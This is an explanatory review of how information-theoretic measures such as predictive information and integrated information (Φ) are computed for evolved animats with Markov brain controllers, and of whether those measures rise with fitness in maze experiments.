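# Information-theoretic measures of evolved animats and artificial agents

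## Animats, Markov brains and the information terms used

An animat is a small simulated agent with sensors, internal units and motors that acts in a simple artificial world. Its controller is typically a network of a dozen or so on/off units, wired by simulated evolution rather than by a designer. Since the 1990s, researchers in neuroscience and artificial life have proposed information-theoretic measures of how complex or integrated such a controller is, or how much it relies on its own internal states. Animats are convenient for testing these measures, but it is much less clear what a high value means. It might correlate with skill at the task, independence from the environment, the pursuit of a goal, or nothing of general interest.

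Animats are attractive to study because an experimenter can log every unit and every state of the world at every time step, and can keep the genome of every ancestor back to the start of the run. Neuroscientists working with a live animal can observe only a fraction of its neurons and none of its ancestors. The simulation also provides exact fitness values. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, point out that biologists can measure expected offspring only for the simplest organisms, whereas in a simulation the number of offspring follows, on average, from performance on a task the experimenter chose.

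Their animat has 12 binary units: six sensors, two motors and four hidden units, which are neither sensors nor motors and can serve as memory. Its world is a long maze of parallel walls, each with one door. Three sensors detect obstacles in front, two detect walls at the sides, and one reads a beacon inside each doorway. The beacon is 1 if the next door lies to the right and 0 if it lies to the left or straight ahead. The signal disappears as soon as the animat leaves the doorway, so to use the signal, the animat has to store that bit until it reaches the next wall.

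### From genome to behaviour

A Markov brain controls this animat. It is an evolvable network of logic gates, and a genome encodes the wiring and the gate functions. In the 2011 version, the genome is a circular list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which a program turns into a network as follows.

1. The program scans the ring for the number 42 followed by 213. This pair marks the start of a gene, and each gene describes one gate. The pair is rare, turning up by chance once in 65,536 pairs.
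2. The next two numbers set how many units the gate reads (at most four) and how many it writes to (at most three).
3. The numbers after those pick out which units. The decoding rule lets a gate read any unit but never write to a sensor.
4. The remaining numbers fill in the gate's table, which has one row for each input pattern and one column for each output pattern. A gate with three inputs and two outputs needs 8 × 4 = 32 entries. The program rescales each row so that it sums to 1, which makes the entries probabilities.

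The program also adds one to every entry before rescaling, so no probability is ever zero. Even the most deterministic single-output gate therefore gives the wrong output about once in 257 times. This is why a hand-written optimal controller in the same format reached only 93% of the maximum score.

The animat's behaviour comes from repeating one update. The world sets the sensors. All gates read the current state at the same moment, and each draws an output at random from the row that matches its input. If several gates write to one unit, the unit turns on when any of them writes a 1. The motor units then move the animat. Edlund and colleagues clear every unit before the gates write, so a value persists only if some gate keeps writing it back. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive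 Processing?* (2019) notes that a Markov brain can still retain past information by rewriting it into a unit at every step.

Later Markov brains differ in many details, so two papers on "Markov brains" may be about rather different machines. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes versions with deterministic gates (whose tables contain only zeros and ones), timers, thresholds, continuous values, and gates that learn during a lifetime.

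Markov brains resemble recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their own output back in at the next step. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) treats both as maps from a "before" state (inputs and old memory) to an "after" state (outputs and new memory). In a standard recurrent network, every node of one layer feeds every node of the next through a weighted sum, and all nodes usually apply the same function to that sum. A Markov brain has sparser wiring, in which each gate reads a few units, has its own logic table, and can be rewired by mutation. This matters a good deal for the measures, because independent runs on the same task produce visibly different circuits, some with feedback loops between hidden units and some without. Hintze and colleagues also believe that sparse wiring suits fine-grained behaviour and the integration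 of information over time, based on their experience with a method they developed rather than a head-to-head test.

### The genetic algorithm and the line of descent

Edlund and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly tests, copies and mutates a population. They ran it 64 times, each with 300 animats for 50,000 generations, starting from random genomes. At each of 300 time steps, an animat earned a score that was higher the closer it was to the last doorway, plus a bonus for every complete pass through the maze. Its fitness was the geometric mean, over ten tries, of its total score divided by the best attainable total, so one complete failure made the fitness zero. The top three animats went into the next generation unchanged. Mutated copies filled the other places, with fitter parents more likely to be copied and no parent copied more than ten times. Each genome had an average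 of one mutation per generation. A new maze replaced the old one every 100 generations to stop the population from adapting to one layout.

There was no crossover, so every animat had exactly one parent. Going back in time, the lineages of the 300 animats in the last generation quickly merge into one. This chain of ancestors is the line of descent, and Edlund and colleagues took the animat at generation 49,000 on it as the final product of each run.

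Ancestors on the line of descent are more reliable to study than the best animat of each generation, which is often just lucky. An animat can top the ranking only because it guessed several door positions correctly, and its score then drops on ten fresh mazes. Ancestors on the line of descent have left descendants over many generations, and their scores scatter around what they achieve on fresh mazes. The line also shows how behavior evolved. In the most successful run, the ancestor at generation 2,000 stepped through an opening when it stood in front of one and otherwise wandered at random (16% of the maximum score). At generation 14,000 it could hold a direction and turn back from side walls (48%). By generation 49,000 it stored the beacon bit and moved the way the beacon had indicated (88%).

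In every study built this way, successive ancestors resemble each other, so fifty points along one line amount to far fewer than fifty independent observations. Edlund and colleagues used one final animat from each of 64 runs as the data points for their significance tests.

### Entropy and mutual information in a three-bit controller

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0.

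A simple example is a controller with one sensor bit S, one memory bit M and one motor bit A. M copies S at every step, so it holds the sensor reading from one step ago. The motor is on at the next step if S and M are both on now, and off otherwise. If the world sets the sensor by a fair coin flip at each step, the four combinations of S and M occur equally often. The motor is then on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits.

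Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(S:A) = H(A) − H(A|S), where H(A|S) is the average uncertainty about A once S is known. If the sensor is off, the motor will be off, so no uncertainty remains. If the sensor is on, the motor's state depends on the memory bit, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(S:A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. When S is read now and A one step later, this quantity is the controller's sensorimotor information. Edlund and colleagues call it predictive information, but other authors use that name for a measure of the controller as a whole.

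Conditional mutual information measures how much information one variable adds about another when a third is known. Here I(M:A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,M) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. The sensor's 0.311 bits and the memory's additional 0.5 bits add up to the full 0.811 bits. The representation measure R also conditions on the sensors, to measure the information that internal states carry about the world beyond the current sensor readings.

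Unconditional mutual information between two units can be zero even when one affects the other. If the gate is changed so that the motor turns on when S and M differ, the motor is equally likely to be on or off given the sensor alone or the memory alone. I(S:A) and I(M:A) are therefore both zero, but I(M:A|S) is one bit.

### Recorded states and imposed states

A transition probability matrix lists, for each present state of a network, the probability of each next state. A network of 12 binary units has 4,096 states, so its full matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. For the three-bit controller with its original gate, four rows are enough, because the environment sets the next sensor value and the gate doesn't take the motor as an input. Each row is a present state of the sensor and memory, and each column is a next state of the memory and motor.

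| Present state | Next: M off, A off | Next: M off, A on | Next: M on, A off | Next: M on, A on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S off, M off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S off, M on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S on, M off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S on, M on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter can fill in such a table by logging the agent at work and counting which state follows which, or by setting the network to each state in turn and recording what it does next. The two methods can give different results. For example, the same controller could be placed in a world where the sensor keeps one value for a whole trial, on in half of the trials and off in the other half. After the first step, memory and sensor always agree, so the middle two rows of the table never occur. In the recorded data, I(S:A) is now 1 bit and I(M:A|S) is 0, as if the memory did nothing. But the wiring is unchanged, and switching the memory off by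 hand while the sensor is on stops the motor. If the experimenter imposes all four combinations of memory and sensor equally often, I(M:A|S) is again 0.5 bits.

Observational measures use recorded states, and interventional measures use imposed states. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, stresses that observational values depend on the environment in which the agent is evaluated, and so are not properties of the agent alone. Interventional values reflect the agent's mechanism more closely, but they give weight to states the agent may never enter, such as those in the middle rows above. Both approaches are valid, but their values are not interchangeable.

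### Competence, autonomy and goals

Studies of animats often conflate competence, autonomy and goal-directedness. Competence is how well an agent scores on its task. Autonomy concerns where its behaviour comes from, and Albantakis splits it into self-determination (how far the system sets its own internal states), closure (whether it forms a unit distinct from its environment) and agency (whether its own mechanisms, rather than outside influences, determine its actions). Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains the agent's behaviour, though definitions vary.

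Agents that perform a task equally well can differ in their internal organisation. In Albantakis's path-following task, 97 of 150 evolved agents completed every training path. Some had loops between hidden units, while in others the only feedback was from single units to themselves. It is even easier to assume by accident that an agent has a goal. Edlund and colleagues write that "The animat's goal is to move as far across the maze as possible", which is a fair description of the fitness function, but a high maze score does not show whether anything in the animat's twelve bits amounts to a goal.

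### From neural complexity to the 2011 animats

The measures came from neuroscience. In 1994 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed "neural complexity", a measure meant to be high when the parts of a network are specialised but work together. One form is C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | X − Xᵢ), which is the entropy of the whole network minus the uncertainty left in each unit once the states of all the others are known, summed over units. C is zero if all units are independent, and with only two units it equals their mutual information.

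Seth and Edelman (2004), in *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, evolved controllers that kept a simulated head and eye fixed on a target. Controllers evolved in rich conditions had higher neural complexity than those evolved in simple ones, and behaved more flexibly and robustly. Yaeger and Sporns (2006), in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, used Polyworld, a simulated ecology in which agents see, eat, fight and mate, and natural selection largely replaces an explicit fitness score. They recorded every neuron from an agent's birth to its death. Over ten runs, neural complexity rose by a modest but statistically significant amount, while mutual information between pairs of neurons tended to fall.

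A rise in complexity over time is weak evidence that selection favoured it, since drift can also produce a trend. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) therefore compared Polyworld runs with a null model without natural selection. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, had already concluded that evolution guides changes in complexity, though not in a single direction. More recently, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved the networks of agents that learn from reward, but they used "neural complexity" in a different sense, to mean the size and structure of the network.

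In their 2011 animat paper, Edlund and colleagues changed the test to whether a measure rises with fitness. The measures they tested included integrated information, which quantifies how far the information in a whole network exceeds that in its parts. They reasoned that a measure which fails to increase while an organism learns to exploit its environment probably does not reflect complex information processing. They conceded that this biases the notion of complexity, because only useful structure then counts as complex. They also restricted the comparison to agents in the same niche, so fitness can be used to rank two maze-runners but not an elephant and an ant.

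## How predictive information and integrated information are computed

The three-bit controller had 0.311 bits of sensorimotor information, and the same calculation works for the maze animat. Its six sensors are treated as one variable, S, with 64 possible states, and its two motors as another, A, with four. An experimenter estimates I(Sₜ : Aₜ₊₁) by counting how often each sensor pattern at time step t is followed by each motor pattern at the next step. Two binary motors have at most 2 bits of entropy, so I(Sₜ : Aₜ₊₁) cannot exceed 2 bits, however many sensors the animat has.

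Predictive information is I(Xₜ : Xₜ₊₁), the mutual information between the present state X of all 12 units in the controller and their state one step later. Its maximum is 12 bits.

### One name for different quantities

Edlund and colleagues use "predictive information" for the sensorimotor quantity and "total information" for the one computed over the whole controller. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) repeated the maze experiment with 126 new runs in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*. They call the sensorimotor quantity "sensory-motor mutual information" and use "predictive information" for the whole controller. This is closer to the term's original meaning, which is the information that the entire past of a data stream carries about its entire future. Edlund and colleagues also cite a robot study by Nihat Ay and others in which "predictive information" refers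 to a third quantity, the information that the motors now carry about the sensors one step later. A published value for an agent's "predictive information" is therefore hard to interpret without checking the formula.

The choice of measure matters most for agents with memory. In the maze, the beacon bit becomes useful several steps after the sensor has lost it, but sensorimotor information spans only one step. Edlund and colleagues describe the extreme case of an animat that navigates entirely from memory, where any correlation between its present sensors and its next movement would be accidental. Predictive information includes stored bits, but it can also be high in a network whose units don't combine information. Twelve unconnected units that each hold their own value reach the full 12 bits if all starting states are equally likely. Integrated information, written Φ, is zero for such a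 network.

### Effective information and the minimum information partition

The 2011 version of Φ compares a network with the same network divided into parts. A partition P sorts the units into k groups that do not overlap. An observer who knows the next state of all the units can work back to their present state, with some remaining uncertainty H(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁). If the observer instead works back group by group, using only each group's own next state, the remaining uncertainty is usually larger. The difference is the effective information across the partition:

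EI(P) = Σᵢ H(Pᵢ,ₜ | Pᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

Here Pᵢ,ₜ is the state of group i at time t. EI is never negative, because ignoring the other groups cannot reduce uncertainty.

An alternative to EI is to subtract the mutual information of the parts from that of the whole. Edlund and colleagues call this the synergistic information and show that it equals EI when all starting states are equally likely. For other distributions, EI is larger by the amount of correlation between the parts at a single moment. This extra term matters a lot when an animat's world drives several of its sensors together.

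EI also depends on where the cuts fall. A cut between two tightly coupled units gives a high value in almost any network, so Φ uses the partition where the groups are most weakly connected. However, splitting off a single unit nearly always gives the lowest EI, even if there is a more natural division elsewhere. To correct for this, Edlund and colleagues divide EI by (k − 1) times the number of units in the smallest group. The minimum information partition is the one with the lowest result.

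Suppose that splitting one unit off a 12-unit network gives an EI of 0.8 bits, and cutting the network in half gives 3 bits. The divisor is 1 for the first partition and 6 for the second, so the normalized values are 0.8 and 0.5. The second partition is selected because its normalized value is lower. Φ is the unnormalized EI across that partition, which is 3 bits. Normalization is used only to select the partition, so Φ can be higher than the lowest EI among the partitions.

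A single disconnected unit makes Φ zero for the entire network, because separating that unit from the rest loses no information. Edlund and colleagues therefore also compute Φ for subsets of the network, and call the subset with the highest Φ the main complex. In one of their examples, a network of seven AND gates, Φ is 0.269 bits for the whole network and 1.327 bits for a main complex of five units. In the evolved maze animats, the Φ of the main complex was almost always below 2 bits. The main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, but occasionally included the memory bit.

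### Two networks of two units

Two binary units, U and V, are enough to show the calculation. All four starting states (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely, so the pair has 2 bits of entropy and each unit has 1.

In the first network, each unit copies the other, so 10 becomes 01. The next state of the pair fully determines its present state, so the whole carries 2 bits from one step to the next. The next state of U depends only on V, which is independent of U, so U's past gives no information about U's future. The same is true for V. The units alone therefore carry 0 bits, and integration is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The formula for EI gives the same result, because each unit alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the whole leaves none, so EI = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. A pair can be cut in only one way, and the divisor for that cut is 1, so Φ is also 2 bits.

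In the second network, each unit copies itself. The whole again carries 2 bits, but each unit carries 1 bit by itself, so integration is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Predictive information is 2 bits in both networks, so it does not distinguish them.

These results depend on the uniform starting states. Edlund and colleagues calculated the animats' Φ from states they recorded while the animats moved through mazes, which are rarely uniformly distributed. If the first network starts in state 10 and runs undisturbed, it alternates between 10 and 01 forever. Because U always flips, its current state perfectly predicts its next one. Looking at both units together adds no information, so Φ falls from 2 bits to 0 even though the wiring is unchanged.

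Using recorded states can also raise Φ. If U and V both copy the same outside fair coin, flipped anew at each step, they always agree, but no information passes from one step to the next. Each unit's previous state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its present state, and the pair's previous state also leaves only 1 bit about the pair's present state, so EI = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

| Network and states | Carried by the whole | Carried by the units alone | Correlation at one moment | EI |
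|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other, uniform states | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each copies itself, uniform states | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copies the other, alternating 10 and 01 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both copy one outside coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, EI is the first number minus the second plus the third. The last row is a concern for animats because a wall can switch on several sensors at once. Part of an animat's Φ in the 2011 version may therefore reflect regularities in what it senses rather than how its controller processes the signals.

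### Each unit as its own part

Searching all partitions soon becomes impractical as networks grow, so both maze studies also calculated EI for the partition that treats every unit as its own part. This quantity is the stochastic interaction, which Ay introduced:

Φ_atom = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ,ₜ | Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

The two papers give different accounts of how EI across the finest partition relates to Φ. Edlund and colleagues write that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Joshi and colleagues write that it is always at least as large as the Φ of the main complex, because Φ is a minimum over all partitions, including this one. Their conclusion is correct, but their argument is incomplete because the search minimizes normalized EI. Splitting a group into smaller groups discards information about how its members relate, so EI can only rise or stay the same. The finest partition therefore gives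 the highest EI, and adding units to the network cannot lower it.

Joshi and colleagues evaluated all four measures on a near-optimal maze controller, nicknamed "Einstein", that they designed by hand. It had 1.08 bits of sensorimotor information, 2.98 bits of predictive information, 1.68 bits of Φ in the main complex and 5.06 bits of stochastic interaction. The controller carries 2.98 bits from one step to the next, so at least 2.08 bits of the stochastic interaction must come from units that are correlated at the same moment, as in the example of the shared coin.

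### Integrated information theory and its third version

Φ comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, presented its third version, IIT 3.0. They start from properties they consider self-evident in every experience, such as its unity, and derive requirements for any physical system that has experiences. They claim that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects, and that Φ is the quantity of that experience.

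The animat studies do not depend on this claim. A program calculates Φ from a network's transition probability matrix, so researchers can test whether Φ rises as animats learn to catch blocks without assuming that the theory is correct. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), which applied IIT 3.0 to evolved controllers, draws conclusions about consciousness only if the theory is correct. But a reader who rejects the theory also loses the main justification for some steps in the calculation. For example, the rule that a unit may belong to only one complex at a time becomes a convention without the premise, given by Oizumi and colleagues, that there is only one experience at a time.

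The 2011 measure was an average over the states that the animats visited. IIT 3.0 uses imposed states and gives a value for one network in one current state. Its calculation has five steps.

1. The experimenter fills in the full transition probability matrix from imposed states, with equal weight for every starting state.
2. For each unit and each combination of units, a program works out what their current state implies about the previous and next states of the network. These two probability distributions are the cause repertoire and the effect repertoire. If an AND gate with three inputs is on, all three inputs must have been on. If it is off, the program can rule out only one of the eight input patterns.
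3. The program then cuts connections by replacing their signals with random noise and measures how much the two repertoires change. It uses the least damaging cut and takes the smaller of the two changes, on the cause side or the effect side. The result is φ ("small phi"), and the program keeps the causes and effects for which φ is highest. A unit or combination with φ above zero is a concept. Four hidden units can form at most 15 concepts, one for each possible combination.
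4. To obtain Φ ("big phi"), the program cuts the network as a whole and measures how far the complete set of concepts changes. These cuts are one-way: they add noise to the connections from one part to the other and leave the return connections intact.
5. The program repeats the fourth step for every subset of two or more units, with all other units fixed in their current states. The subset with the highest Φ is the main complex.

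The distance in steps 3 and 4 is the earth mover's distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another. Each movement is the probability moved times the number of units that differ between the two states. Moving a probability of 0.25 from state 110 to state 100 therefore counts as 0.25, while moving it from 110 to 001 counts as 0.75.

The two units that copy each other, which gave 2 bits before, now have a Φ of 1. If U is on, V must have been on one step earlier and will be on one step later. Without that constraint, each state of V would have a probability of 0.5. Turning the unconstrained distribution into the constrained one means moving a probability of 0.5 across one unit, so U has a φ of 0.5 for both the past and the future. V also has a φ of 0.5, and the pair adds nothing beyond its members. A one-way cut in either direction removes the cause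 of one concept and the effect of the other, so both disappear. Each contributes its φ of 0.5 times its total distance of 1 (0.5 for the past and 0.5 for the future), so Φ is 1. When each unit copies itself, there is no connection between them to cut, so Φ is still 0.

### Why feed-forward networks have zero Φ

Because the cut is one-way, Φ is zero if signals flow only from one part of a network to the other. The program can cut the missing return path, which changes nothing. Oizumi and colleagues compare the receiving part to an employee who transcribes a company's board meetings but cannot give the board feedback, and so is not part of it. A purely feed-forward network always has a Φ of zero, even if it behaves exactly like a network with feedback. A single unit with a loop to itself may serve as memory, but it cannot form a complex because it has no parts to separate.

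The 2011 measure has no such rule. Suppose a sensor follows a coin flip and a motor copies the sensor one step later. The sensor's next state gives no information about its present state, and the same is true for the motor. Together, however, their next states determine the sensor's present state, because the motor's next state is a copy of it. EI is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In IIT 3.0 the same pair has a Φ of 0. This is why the main complexes of the 2011 maze animats could consist of sensors and motors, whereas those of the 2014 animats could contain only hidden units.

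Albantakis and colleagues count the concepts in the whole controller, including its feed-forward parts, and calculate Φ for the main complex alone. In one of their illustrations, a controller with four hidden units has six concepts. Three of the hidden units form the main complex, which has four concepts and a Φ of 0.92. Each value applies to one state, so they average the values over all the states that an animat enters during 128 test trials, weighting each state by how often it occurs. The averages therefore depend partly on the animat's observed behaviour, although the Φ of each state is calculated from imposed states.

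### The 2023 version and comparisons between versions

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, replaced much of this calculation. Imposed states and one-way cuts remain, but the program no longer compares whole distributions. It selects the one previous state and the one next state that the current state specifies most strongly, and it measures how much a cut weakens each. On the effect side, the formula is

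φₑ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

where p is the probability of the selected next state and p_cut is its probability after the cut. (If the cut raises the probability, φₑ is zero.) A next state that is certain before the cut and has a probability of one quarter afterwards gives 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. If its probability before the cut is only one half, the result is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. Noise lowers the value twice, through the logarithm and through the factor in front of it. The unit is the "ibit", to distinguish it from an ordinary bit.

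A system's φₛ is the smaller of its cause and effect values across the least damaging cut. A new normalization, based on the number of connections a cut could affect, selects this cut. The complex is the set of units with the highest φₛ, so φₛ plays the role that Φ had in IIT 3.0. Φ is now a sum over the internal structure of the complex, including the φ values of "distinctions", which correspond roughly to the old concepts, and of "relations", which are overlaps between the causes and effects of different distinctions. Single units are no longer excluded, and in one worked example a unit on its own has a φₛ of 0.04.

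| | 2011 animat measure | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Recorded during behaviour | Imposed | Imposed |
| Effect of a cut | More uncertainty about the earlier state | Change in the set of concepts | Lower probability of one selected cause and effect |
| Direction of cuts | Both ways | One way | One way or both |
| Scale | Bits | Earth mover's distance | Ibits |
| Quantity that selects the complex | Φ | Φ | φₛ |
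| Chain from sensor to motor | Can be above zero | Zero | Zero |

Values in these columns cannot be converted from one version to another, since the versions can disagree even on whether a network is integrated at all. Joshi and colleagues' hand-designed maze controller has a Φ of 1.68 bits, and the fittest animat in the hardest block-catching task of 2014 has an average Φ of 1.13 in IIT 3.0. To tell which controller is more integrated, one would have to evaluate both with the same version and the same rule for choosing and weighting their states.

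## Lineage studies of whether the measures rise with fitness

Edlund and colleagues tested whether six measures rise with fitness. They placed the final animat from each of their 64 runs ten times in each of ten new mazes, scored its fitness, and computed the measures from the states they recorded. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between fitness and each measure across the 64 animats. It is 1 if fitness and the measure rank the animats in the same order, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

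| Measure | Rank correlation with final fitness |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.937 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.784 |
| Correlation between all units at one moment | 0.776 |
| Sensorimotor information | 0.63 |
| Synergistic information, with each unit as its own part | 0.553 |
| Predictive information | 0.335 |

All six correlations are statistically significant (p = 0.007 for the weakest), and so is the gap between Φ and sensorimotor information. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011), a review that also describes the experiment, calls Φ of the main complex "the clear winner".

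Predictive information ranks last, even though it covers all 12 units. The amount of information a controller carries from one step to the next therefore poorly predicts how well it runs the maze. The result in the third row is more surprising because its measure involves no passage of time. Stochastic interaction adds synergistic information to this measure, but this raises the correlation with fitness only from 0.776 to 0.784. Some of the agreement with fitness could therefore come from the correlations that walls produce among an animat's sensors, rather than from how its controller combines signals.

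### How the best controllers remember the door signal

The fittest of the 64 animats, which reached 88% of the maximum score, needs only one hidden unit to use the beacon.

1. In a doorway, the memory unit turns off if the beacon is on, and turns on if the beacon is off.
2. The unit feeds back to itself, which preserves the value until the animat reaches the next wall.
3. At the wall, the animat moves right if the unit is off and left if it is on.
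4. Once the animat is moving along the wall, the memory unit switches back on. The left motor, which also feeds back to itself, now preserves the direction of travel.
5. If the animat bumps into a side wall, the side sensors reverse the motors. When a door appears in front, it steps through.

Only nine of the controller's 17 gates do this work, and those nine include two redundant pairs. The other three hidden units have connections but no effect on fitness, though Edlund and colleagues suggest that they may have been useful earlier in the run.

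Another run reached 74% with a different circuit. Its memory unit is on by default, which amounts to assuming that the beacon will not point right. If the beacon does point right, the unit turns off until the animat starts moving right. The unit then turns back on, but the animat ignores the unit while moving right. This works because the controller can read its own motors, so the memory unit and the motors form a loop.

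Edlund and colleagues expected sensorimotor information to become a worse guide to fitness as animats relied more on memory. It was a poor guide in the 74% run but a good one in the 88% run, where the animats also used memory, and they had no explanation for the difference. They suggest that Φ is a better guide because it reflects how a controller combines memory with incoming signals. That may be right, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the main complex only occasionally included the memory unit.

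### One bit of memory divides the runs

The final fitness values fall into two clusters, one above 70% and one below about 60%. An animat must use the beacon to get past 70%, and using the beacon takes at least one bit of memory. One run used the beacon and still stayed below 60%. Each correlation in the table therefore partly reflects a single yes-or-no difference between runs.

If half of the runs evolved memory, and every animat in that half beat every animat in the other half on both fitness and the measure, the rank correlation over all the runs would average 0.75 even if fitness and the measure were unrelated within each half. The average would be lower if the groups were unequal. Stochastic interaction and correlation at one moment are barely above this level, so the split between runs with and without memory could account for most of their correlation with fitness. Φ is well above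 it, at 0.937, which with two equal halves requires a correlation of about 0.75 within each half as well.

So Φ probably distinguishes between animats that all have memory, or between animats that all lack it, but it might do so only because of other abrupt steps. For example, an animat that can hold a direction scores much higher than one that wanders at random, though neither uses the beacon. Edlund and colleagues report only correlations over all 64 runs, so it is hard to tell whether Φ rises smoothly with skill or in a few steps.

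The same problem is worse within a single lineage. In the most successful run, all the measures rose early, changed markedly around generation 15,000, when the animats began to use the beacon, and levelled off as fitness did. Edlund and colleagues recorded this lineage every 500 generations, which gives about 100 points. But if fitness and Φ both jump once and then stay level, that single event can produce a high correlation across all 100 points. Anything else that changed at the same time would correlate with fitness too.

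### The 2013 replication

Joshi and colleagues ran each of their 126 histories for 60,000 generations and measured the animat on the line of descent every 1,000 generations. With one animat from each history, as in 2011, the rank correlation between Φ and fitness was 0.79, which is still strong but well below 0.937. The gap is about four standard errors by the usual approximation, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Small differences in method could contribute. For example, Joshi and colleagues looked for the main complex by removing one unit at a time, whereas the 2011 definition compares all subsets.

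They also calculated a separate coefficient for each history, from about 60 ancestors on a single line. These coefficients varied widely, with a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.24. Since no correlation can exceed 1, this mean and variance imply that at least one coefficient must be negative, which means that Φ tended to be lower in the fitter ancestors of that history.

Joshi and colleagues justify using points along a lineage by appeal to ergodicity, the idea that one process observed for long enough passes through the same range of states as many separate processes observed at one time. They add that each run must last long enough to explore much of the space of possible genomes. It's doubtful that the maze runs do. A lineage starts from a random genome and gains fitness over time, and whether it finds the memory trick can determine its fitness for tens of thousands of generations. If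 every lineage had sampled the same range of controllers, the 126 coefficients should have been fairly similar. Sixty closely related points would produce some scatter anyway, but the observed spread hardly supports the assumption of ergodicity.

### A rising minimum without a maximum

In the 2013 study, Joshi and colleagues plotted each measure against fitness for all the sampled ancestors, roughly 7,500 animats. Their main finding was a lower limit that rises with fitness. For Φ of the main complex, this limit is sharp, with many points just above it and none below. Sensorimotor information and predictive information have similar lower limits, and the one for predictive information remained when the team compared states up to eight steps apart instead of one.

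The measures have no matching upper edge apart from their mathematical limits. Animats with the same fitness can have very different values of Φ. Joshi and colleagues call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different circuits can do the same job. Extra circuitry did not lower their animats' fitness, so selection did not favor removing it. In an animal, additional neurons use energy, so the spread above the minimum might be narrower. "Einstein", their hand-designed controller, lies just above the lower edge for its fitness, as one might expect of a circuit with nothing left over from earlier evolution.

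A lower bound and a correlation support different inferences. If the lower bound on Φ rises with fitness, an animat with low Φ cannot be very fit, but one with high Φ may be fit or unfit. The correlation between Φ and fitness depends on how far the animats lie above the bound, as a hypothetical example with four animats shows.

| Fitness | Minimum Φ at that fitness | Φ with nothing to spare | Φ with surplus in the two weakest |
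|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation with fitness is 1 in the third column and −0.8 in the fourth, although the minimum is the same in both. Joshi and colleagues attribute the high correlation found in 2011 to data points that lay close to the lower edge, and say that the correlation weakens as more points lie further above it.

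The bound is based on observation rather than proof. Nobody in these experiments tried to build a fit animat with the lowest possible Φ, and selection did not reward a low Φ. There is at least a general reason to expect a minimum for sensorimotor information. Joshi and colleagues cite Ashby's law of requisite variety, which connects successful control to the information flowing from sensors to motors. An animat whose movements don't depend on its sensors will miss most of the doors. The case for Φ is weaker. In IIT 3.0, behaviour alone cannot impose a minimum, because a feed-forward network, which has a Φ of zero, can produce the same behaviour. Such a network generally needs more units, so any minimum would have to come from a limit on the size of the controller.

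Later descriptions of these results are stronger than the data support. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, cite the two maze studies, which they co-authored, as evidence of "a monotonic relationship between (simulated) integrated information and adaptation". They write that the better adapted an individual animat is, the higher the integrated information of its main complex. If this were literally true, the rank correlation would be 1, but Joshi and colleagues found 0.79. "Monotonic" fairly describes the minimum Φ at each level of fitness, but not the Φ of individual animats. Tononi and Koch do mention limits on the number of units and connections when they explain why evolution should favour integration, and their argument depends on those limits.

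The website of the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, Tononi's group at the University of Wisconsin, goes further and describes greater internal complexity as "leading to better performance and greater fitness". The 2013 data suggest that a fit animat needs some minimum complexity, but they are not evidence that adding complexity would make an animat fitter.

### What happens without selection

Joshi and colleagues ran two controls to test whether high Φ requires selection. In the first, they chose parents at random from the start, so a good score brought no advantage. These animats never became noticeably fit.

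In the second experiment, Joshi and colleagues let 64 populations evolve normally for 45,000 generations. Φ varied widely among the animats on the lines of descent, reaching up to 1.57 bits, and the best fitness was 91.27%. They then chose parents at random while mutation continued. Within 1,000 generations, the highest fitness was 0.03%, with a Φ of 0.12 bits.

The second control is more informative because it began with the animats at generation 45,000, whose Φ could either rise or fall. *Evolutionary Trends*, an article in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, explains that comparing ancestors with descendants reveals little if the ancestor is about as simple as possible, since its descendants can hardly become simpler. Without selection, the animats' Φ fell, so random drift doesn't account for the high values in this system.

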